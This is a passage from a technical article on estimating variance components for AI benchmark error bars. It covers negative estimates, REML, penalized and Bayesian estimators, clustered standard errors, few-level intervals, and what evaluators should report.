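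| MIVQUE with no prior weight on groups | Poor for the between-group variance and very poor for the within-group variance when the former is at least as large as the latter, even with mildly unequal groups |

Maximum likelihood estimates small components well partly because it is biased toward zero. The warning about MIVQUE with no prior weight on groups matters most for AI evaluations, because SAS uses this version by default. Item variance was about three times the seed variance for the median model on LeetCode, within the range where the method did badly. In a paired comparison of two training runs, where item variance is a small fraction of seed variance, the default should do little harm.

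### Penalizing a variance of zero

Chung, Rabe-Hesketh, Gelman and colleagues (2013) wanted an estimate that is never exactly zero but needs no more computing than lme4 already does. In *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, they add a penalty to the log-likelihood that becomes infinitely large as the standard deviation approaches zero. By default, they add the logarithm of the standard deviation. The penalized estimate is also the posterior mode under a gamma prior whose density is zero at zero.

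The method assumes that a variance of exactly zero is implausible, which is reasonable for most prompts and graders because two wordings or two judges are almost never exactly equivalent. When the ordinary estimate is zero, the default moves it about one standard error above zero, so the result remains consistent with the data.

Applied to the REML likelihood in the prompt example, the penalty gives a prompt standard deviation of 2.2 points when the two mean squares are equal. If all five prompts had exactly the same average, it would still give 1.3 points. An evaluator who expects tiny prompt effects may find this hard to accept, and the bias in the variance is large:

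| Estimator | Average estimate if the true variance is 0 | If the true variance is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squares or MINQUE | 0 | 4.0 |
| Truncation or constrained REML | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Rao and Chaubey, with a correct guess of 4 | – | 1.4 |
| Rao and Chaubey, with a guess of 4 | 0.8 | – |
| Hartung | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Penalized REML | about 5.5 | about 10 |

Chung and colleagues report that their default gives better estimates of model parameters and standard errors than maximum likelihood or REML. This is consistent with the table, because the averages in its last row depend heavily on occasional large estimates, and for an error bar, a variance that is somewhat too high may be less harmful than one of exactly zero. But the penalized estimates are a poor choice for averaging over benchmarks. The penalty has less influence as the number of levels grows, but the relevant levels here are the five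 prompts, not the 200 items.

### Priors when there are few levels

A full Bayesian analysis gives a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. The evaluator chooses a prior distribution for each standard deviation and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. If the prior covers only positive values, the posterior does too.

With few levels, the prior can decide the result. Suppose again that the prompt and residual mean squares are equal, so that the unbiased estimate of the prompt variance is zero. A common choice of prior is the half-normal, a bell curve centered on zero with the negative half removed. About two thirds of its probability lies below its scale. The same scores then give these results for the prompt standard deviation:

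| Scale of the prior | Prior median | Posterior median | Value that the posterior puts 95% of its probability below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 points | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 points | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

An evaluator with the first prior would be almost certain that prompts matter by less than 2 points, while an evaluator with the last one couldn't rule out 5. In the first row the scores have hardly changed the prior, because five averages contain little information about how much prompts vary in general. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) used Bayesian variance components to study how 16 language models rated mathematics lessons, with only three families of prompts. They attribute 15% of the error to the choice of model and prompt, and the prompt part of that figure is likely to be sensitive to the prior.

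The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is a Bayesian framework and software package for AI evaluations. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it particularly for small data sets, such as agent benchmarks where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Its models nest answers within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. All the levels are estimated together, so the estimate for a group with little data also draws on data from the other groups.

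In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and about 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model works in log-odds, with a half-normal prior of scale 0.1 on the standard deviation between domains. For a language model near 50% accuracy, 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of 37 points is practically impossible under this prior.

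Luettgau and colleagues don't report the resulting standard deviation between domains, but it is easy to approximate, because with thousands of answers the two domain averages are nearly exact. They are 1.78 apart in log-odds, which gives a sample standard deviation of 1.26. The most probable value under each prior is:

| Scale of the half-normal prior | Most probable standard deviation between domains |
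|---|---|
| 0.1 (used in the example) | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | about 0.7 |
| 1 | about 0.9 |

If 0.35 is the true value and the overall mean is the midpoint of the two domains, 95% of new domains should have an accuracy between 52% and 81%. Both domains in the data are outside that range.

The prior did not visibly distort the results Luettgau and colleagues wanted. Their estimates for the two domains match the raw averages, because thousands of answers outweigh any prior on a domain's own accuracy. But the prior would distort predictions of accuracy in a third domain made from the same fit. Luettgau and colleagues defend priors as a way to make assumptions explicit so that other researchers can criticize them, and they recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting the model. That check would probably have revealed the problem with this prior, since simulated domains would almost never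 have differed by anything close to 37 points. An evaluator with three to five prompts or graders should also refit with a prior several times wider and report both answers.

### Mixed models for right-or-wrong answers

NIST recommends a related approach, generalized linear mixed models, which put the random effects on a scale such as log-odds. Keller and colleagues fitted these models to results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For generalized accuracy, the mixed models gave similar scores to simple averaging but narrower confidence intervals.

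The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the data, such as how difficulty is distributed across questions. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions. In Luettgau and colleagues' data from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, most tasks had a success rate of 0% or 100%. A model that let success probabilities vary more freely fitted these data better than a standard one.

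Mixed models also separate item variance from seed variance. NIST reports that a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies, so the total variance was about the same for both. But the models answered each penguin question more consistently, and the penguin questions differed more in difficulty. An evaluator with a fixed budget would therefore benefit more from extra seeds on the fallacies task than on the penguin task.

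Ruling out negative values does little harm in this kind of analysis, because the estimated item variance is usually far from zero. It would do more harm if an evaluator added a prompt term with five levels to the same model, because the estimated prompt variance would then often be zero, as it is with constrained REML.

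## Whether negative estimates invalidate a reported error bar

The objection that MINQUE and the mean-square method can produce negative variance estimates mostly fails for an error bar on a benchmark's average score, but it succeeds for several other uses of the same estimates. The objection has three steps, each partly right. First, a variance can't be negative, so a negative estimate is useless. Second, error bars are sums of variance components, so a negative component makes the error bar invalid. Third, other estimators never go below zero, so evaluators should use those.

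One invented example is enough to test all three steps. An evaluator poses 200 items under five prompt variants, with one seed per cell. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −0.25, as on exams that penalize guessing. (A "point" below is a hundredth of the full mark. The calculations are new and assume normally distributed effects.)

| | Mean square | Estimated variance component |
|---|---|---|
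| Items | 0.90 | (0.90 − 0.10)/5 = 0.16 |
| Prompts | 0.06 | (0.06 − 0.10)/200 = −0.0002 |
| Residual | 0.10 | 0.10 |

### Whether a negative estimate is useless

The prompt mean square is 0.6 times the residual mean square, so the estimate of prompt variance is negative. If the true prompt standard deviation were 4.4 points, a ratio this low would occur in only 2.5% of evaluations. The 95% interval for the prompt standard deviation therefore runs from 0 to 4.4 points. Despite the negative estimate, this result gives an evaluator evidence that a typical rewording doesn't shift the score by as much as 10 points.

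If the prompt mean square had been 0.11 instead, the estimated variance would be +0.00005. That is a standard deviation of 0.7 points, with an interval from 0 to 6.4 points. Few people would call that estimate useless, yet its interval allows a larger prompt effect than the negative estimate's interval does.

The upper limit keeps falling as the prompt mean square falls. When the prompt mean square is below about 12% of the residual mean square, the limit is negative and the interval is empty. A very short interval produced this way comes from an unusual draw or a wrong model, so the evaluator shouldn't take its shortness as a sign of precision.

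The first step of the objection is right that −0.0002 fails as a single number for how much prompts matter. Evaluators usually want a standard deviation, because it is in the same units as the score, and a negative variance estimate has no real square root.

### From components to the error bar

With one seed per cell, the variance of the average score is σ²(I)/N + σ²(P)/V + σ²(R)/(NV). Substituting the mean-square estimates gives

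(item MS − residual MS)/(NV) + (prompt MS − residual MS)/(NV) + residual MS/(NV)

where MS stands for mean square. One of the two subtracted residual terms cancels the last term, which leaves

estimated variance of the average = (item MS + prompt MS − residual MS)/(NV)

In the example, this variance is (0.90 + 0.06 − 0.10)/1,000, or 0.00086, which gives a standard error of 2.93 points. The negative component makes the error bar slightly shorter, but the error bar can still be calculated because the total variance is positive.

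If the evaluator sets the prompt component to zero, the second of the three terms disappears and the rest add up to

item MS/(NV)

which gives 3.00 points. This is a familiar formula. When a model answers each question several times, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and then calculating the standard error from those averages. The averages have a variance of item MS/V, and dividing by N gives the same expression. Treating the answers to each item as a cluster also gives it, apart from a factor of about (N − 1)/N, which is negligible with 200 items.

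*Clustered standard errors* allow for correlation between scores in the same group. The variance includes the sum of the products of deviations for every pair of scores in a group. Clustering often makes a large difference. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 percentage points with clustering by passage and 0.44 without it. On MGSM, which poses the same math problems in several languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86.

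Truncating a negative prompt component to zero gives the accepted error bar that an evaluator would have reported if they had ignored prompt variance. This is a sensible minimum because the variance of the average always includes the item and residual parts, and item MS/(NV) estimates their sum without bias. Keeping the negative component gives an error bar below that minimum, as if allowing for other prompts had made the score more certain. Truncation is therefore better for a single published error bar, but its upward bias makes it unsuitable for estimates that will be averaged.

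The whole expression can be negative only if the item and prompt estimates are both negative. That practically never happens with one model's score, but it could happen with the difference between two nearly identical models. If neither items nor prompts had any effect on that difference, the whole expression would be negative in about 1% of evaluations with 200 items and five prompts.

### Two-way clustering has the same problem

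Economists often have data that cluster in two ways at once, such as by company and by year. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) explains their variance formula, which in this example adds the variance clustered by company to the variance clustered by year, then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of company and year. Without the subtraction, the formula would count pairs of observations from the same company and year twice.

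For a complete table of items and prompts, the result before any small-sample correction works out to

(N − 1)(V − 1)/(NV) × (item MS + prompt MS − residual MS)/(NV)

The two-way clustered estimate equals the unbiased estimate above multiplied by a number slightly below 1, so the two always have the same sign. An evaluator who switches from variance components to two-way clustering can therefore still get negative values. In the example, the factor is about 0.8 and the standard error is 2.6 points, lower than with clustering by item alone.

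*Cluster-Robust Inference* gives two remedies. The first is to leave out the subtracted term, which is valid in large samples under some assumptions and gives about 3.1 points here. The second is to adjust the matrix of estimated variances and covariances so that no variance is negative, though a variance can still be zero. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) notes that one two-way estimator that is guaranteed to be conservative is often too large.

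*Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) points out that in large samples the two-way variance shouldn't be smaller than either one-way variance. An evaluator could therefore report the item-clustered variance whenever the two-way estimate is below it. With the unbiased formula, this is the same as setting a negative prompt component to zero, because the two-way estimate is below item MS/(NV) exactly when the prompt mean square is below the residual mean square.

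Bias corrections can also produce negative variance estimates. These were so rare in the simulations for *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) that dropping the affected runs gave virtually the same results as replacing the negative estimates by the paper's method.

### Whether another estimator fixes the error bar

Estimators with a lower limit of zero avoid negative estimates, and the table shows how much this helps in the example. The last column applies when an evaluator uses the pilot's components to put an error bar on a score from the same number of items but only one prompt, so that σ²(P) counts in full.

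| Prompt variance used | Prompt standard deviation | Standard error, average over five prompts | Standard error, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative estimate kept | none | 2.93 | 3.3 |
| Truncated, or constrained REML | 0 | 3.00 | 3.6 |
| Penalized REML | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

For the five-prompt average, the choice of estimator hardly matters. All three give about 3 points, and even the upper limit is only 20% above the truncated figure.

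An evaluator could badly misjudge the uncertainty of a one-prompt score. Truncation gives a standard error of 3.6 points, but the same data are also compatible with 5.7. Switching from mean squares to constrained REML, which many would consider the proper solution, changes 3.3 to 3.6 but does not address the larger uncertainty. The penalized estimate goes further in the right direction, though most of its 1.8 points comes from the penalty.

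### Few levels matter more than the sign

The 4.4 in the last row is so high because there are only five prompts. Suppose the evaluator could observe the levels of a source perfectly, with no seed noise or item noise at all. The standard deviation of those levels would still be a rough estimate of the standard deviation in the population they came from. The 95% interval runs between these multiples of the estimate:

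| Levels | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |

More items don't help, since the table already assumes perfect measurement of each level. The problem affects positive estimates just as much. *CyclicJudge* measured the average leniency of five judges almost exactly, and for Qwen's answers the standard deviation across judges was about 1.1 on the ten-point scale. If the five are a sample of possible judges, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 0.65 to 3.1. The estimate was well above zero, but an error bar that uses it could be too short by a factor of almost three.

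*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that error bars can be too narrow when a factor has few levels. For a small math model, Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of a school math problem from one template. The average score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, were equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they covered the true value only 51% of the time.

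The usual repair is to resample whole templates, so that the interval reflects the differences between them. This raised coverage to 85%, still well short of 95%. On SWE-bench Verified, where Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time from a limited number of code repositories, the same repair did worse:

| Repositories in the sample | Coverage of 95% intervals from resampling repositories |
|---|---|
| 8 | 91% |
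| 4 | 82% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 1 | 0% |

This method can't produce a negative variance estimate, but its estimate is useless when there is only one repository. The program then draws that repository every time, so the estimated variance is zero and the interval has no width.

Qiu's solution is to take the missing variance from other data. The evaluator multiplies the ordinary standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

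where m is the number of problems per source and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between sources. For GSM-Symbolic, a pilot on other questions put ρ at 0.74, so ten problems per template call for an interval 2.8 times as wide. Coverage rose to 93%. On SWE-bench Verified, earlier submissions to the public leaderboard supplied ρ, and coverage was 94 to 95% even with one repository. Planning from only three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as from ten. The correction did fail for a different score, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage with ten templates was only 76%.

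Evaluators could treat prompts the same way. If a laboratory has tried five prompt variants on each of 50 benchmarks, the pooled estimate has 200 degrees of freedom instead of four. With perfect measurement and the same prompt variance everywhere, the multiples in the table would narrow to 0.91 and 1.11. A rough average from 50 benchmarks is probably better than a very noisy estimate from one, even though prompt variance surely differs between benchmarks and Qiu warns that ρ is specific to a particular pair of model and benchmark. The pool should include the negative estimates.

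### Intervals for a variance component

The estimate alone provides little information about prompts or graders, so it should be reported with an interval. Three methods for calculating the interval are common, and all of them work poorly when a factor has few levels.

*Satterthwaite's method* treats a combination of mean squares as if it were one mean square, and calculates how many degrees of freedom it should have. For the standard error of the five-prompt average, it gives 148 degrees of freedom and an interval from 2.6 to 3.3 points, which excludes the 3.6 from the earlier table. The method goes wrong because it calculates the uncertainty of the mean squares from their observed values. The prompt mean square happened to be small, so its four degrees of freedom have little effect on the result. For the prompt variance itself, the method multiplies the estimate by two positive numbers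 to get the ends of the interval, so a negative estimate gives an absurd interval that lies entirely below zero.

*Generalized confidence intervals* use simulation. For each source, the program divides the sum of squares by a random draw from the chi-squared distribution with the right degrees of freedom, which gives a plausible value for the expected mean square. It calculates the component from these values, repeats the process thousands of times, replaces negative results with zero and takes the middle 95% as the interval. In the example, about two thirds of the draws for the prompt variance are negative, and the upper end of the interval is again a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The method also works for the whole standard error, but it assumes normally distributed effects, which may be wrong for prompts.

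The *bootstrap* resamples the data and needs no such assumption, but it can't produce prompts the evaluator never tried. Five prompts allow only 126 different resamples, and the variance within them is on average a fifth too small. Qiu's coverage figures show the consequences. Resampling items is much safer because a benchmark usually has hundreds of them.

Even hundreds of questions may be too few for the simplest formulas. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and checked how often different intervals contained the true accuracy. The usual interval, ±1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores are approximately normal. At 100 questions, this interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and it did worse on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals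 also fell short. On small benchmarks with grouped questions, clustered standard errors didn't restore the right coverage. Of the methods compared in that setting, only a Bayesian model that included the groups did.

The most obvious failure occurs when a model answers all 20 questions of a benchmark correctly. The estimated variance p̄(1 − p̄) is then zero, so the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. As with the single repository, the interval fails because the variance estimate is exactly zero, and here the formula can never give a negative estimate. For independent right-or-wrong answers, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula that statistical software includes, or a simple Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Both start at about 84% in this case.

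Wang regards the problem as less serious at 100 questions, where the errors matter only in the tails. At that size, 92.5% coverage from a 95% interval is a small flaw compared with omitting a judge or prompt effect, but the flaw is not small on a benchmark of 20 tasks.

### Where the objection holds

Some uses of variance components need each component by itself, and there a negative value does spoil the result.

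**Percentage shares.** Many papers show how much each source contributes to the variance as slices of a whole. In the example, the shares of the variance of the five-prompt average are:

| | Negative estimate kept | Prompt variance set to zero | Prompt variance at its upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 93% | 89% | 62% |
| Prompts | −5% | 0% | 31% |
| Residual | 12% | 11% | 8% |

*AI Cartography* (2026), which divides up the variance of scores across benchmarks, defines its components as nonnegative and its shares as numbers between 0 and 1. This makes the shares possible to chart, since a chart can't show a slice of −5%, but it can hide how little the data determine. A reader who sees a 0% share for prompts wouldn't guess that a 31% share also fits the same scores.

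Stanford AIMS Lab defines reliability as the share of score variance that reflects real differences between the things being measured. Suppose the five columns of the example are five models instead of five prompts. The estimated reliability of their average scores is 1 − 0.10/0.06, or −0.67, which has no meaning as a share. If the estimate of an error component is negative instead, the estimated reliability can exceed 1. Unbiased variance estimates don't justify reporting such values, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. Setting the negative reliability to zero is reasonable, but with only five models, the 95% interval extends up to 0.80.

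If a design study uses the prompt variance estimate of −0.0002, the projected variance for 2,000 items and one prompt is 0.26/2,000 − 0.0002, which is negative. The projection also implies that more prompts would make the score less precise. Setting the prompt variance to zero gives a projected standard error of 1.1 points, while using the upper limit gives 4.6. Truncation therefore makes the projection possible but far too optimistic, and it implies that adding prompts has no benefit. A design study should use the upper limit too, or a value from earlier evaluations.

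Large variance components cause less trouble. In Messing's simulations under the default settings, design studies picked the most useful single change every time. For the AILuminate safety benchmark, three prompts and three judges were projected to cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats was projected to cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

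Wang found that item variance is the hardest component to estimate in a paired comparison of similar models, but the evaluator can calculate the error bar on the observed difference without estimating it. The evaluator averages each item's results across seeds, takes the variance of those averages and divides by N, without subtracting anything.

A negative estimate becomes a problem when the evaluator uses it to predict how much more seeds would shrink the error bar. In the two training runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, the seed variance was 36 times the item variance. If the item variance is set to 1, task averages over two seeds should have a variance of 1 + 36/2 = 19. If that variance comes out at 17.5 by chance, the item estimate is 17.5 − 18 = −0.5. The projected variance for 100 seeds per task is then −0.5 + 0.36 = −0.14, which is impossible. Truncating the item estimate to zero gives 0.36,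 but the true value is 1.36, so the projected standard error is about half what it should be.

A negative estimate of prompt variance doesn't show that prompts don't matter, and neither does a REML estimate of zero or a significance test that fails to reject zero. To support that claim, the evaluator needs an upper limit on the variance that is small enough to ignore. Messing's four MMLU prompt variants had nearly equal accuracies, but with only four, the standard deviation among sensible wordings in general could still be 2 to 3 points.

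An evaluator can lower the upper limit by using more prompts or more items. Suppose the prompt and residual mean squares turn out equal, as they roughly should if prompts have no effect. With the example's residual variance, getting the upper limit below 2 points then takes about 31 prompts on 200 items (6,200 answers) or five prompts on 2,000 items (10,000 answers).

Stanford AIMS Lab suggests keeping a term in the model if it changes the conclusion, even if it is not statistically significant. By that standard, the example's error bar for a one-prompt score should still include prompt variance, which could widen it from 3.6 points to 5.7.

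### What published error bars include

Negative estimates have affected few published error bars because few are calculated from variance components. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated out prompt, temperature or interaction variance. SWE-bench and Tau-bench, a test of agents that use tools, report scores without intervals. MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test agents on machine learning work, report the standard error across repeated runs.

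System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, can have the same gap. Messing quotes the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, in which OpenAI describes computing intervals by resampling the attempts at each problem and acknowledges that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals." Such intervals omit both item variance and prompt variance. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53 to 70% smaller than the full ones. The difference between 2.93 and 3.00 is trivial by comparison.

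NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026, and one of the draft's three sections covers analyzing and reporting results. In a comment on the draft, Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability* argued that accuracy isn't enough and that evaluators should make reliability an objective from the start. In announcing a separate publication on statistical models, NIST warned that common ways of reporting results may not quantify uncertainty accurately. That publication presents variance decomposition as useful context for a score. The July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026) does not cover how to interpret results.

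### What to report

Four facts about each component would let readers judge an error bar for themselves.

- **The signed estimate.** Other evaluators can then average it with theirs, and a strongly negative value can alert them to a missing term in the model.
- **An interval.** It separates "prompts hardly matter" from "we can't tell", which a zero does not.
- **The number of levels.** Miller already recommends printing the number of questions and clusters next to a score. The numbers of prompts and graders belong there for the same reason.
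- **The rule for negative estimates.** In the example, the rule decides whether a one-prompt score has a standard error of 3.3 or 3.6 points.

For the example, the report could read: "The standard error is 3.0 points for new items and the average of five prompts. The estimated prompt variance is −2 squared points (95% interval 0 to 20, five variants), which we set to zero in the standard error. For a single new prompt, the standard error could be as high as 5.7 points." This fits in a table note, and readers don't need to know what MINQUE is to understand it.

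Evaluators who have room for more should publish the item-level scores, labeled by item, prompt, seed and grader, so that readers can apply whichever estimator they prefer. For the simpler calculations, the Python library *evalci* (2026) computes clustered and paired error bars from a table of items. Its documentation paper says that the statistics are decades old and that evaluators lacked a standard, tested implementation.
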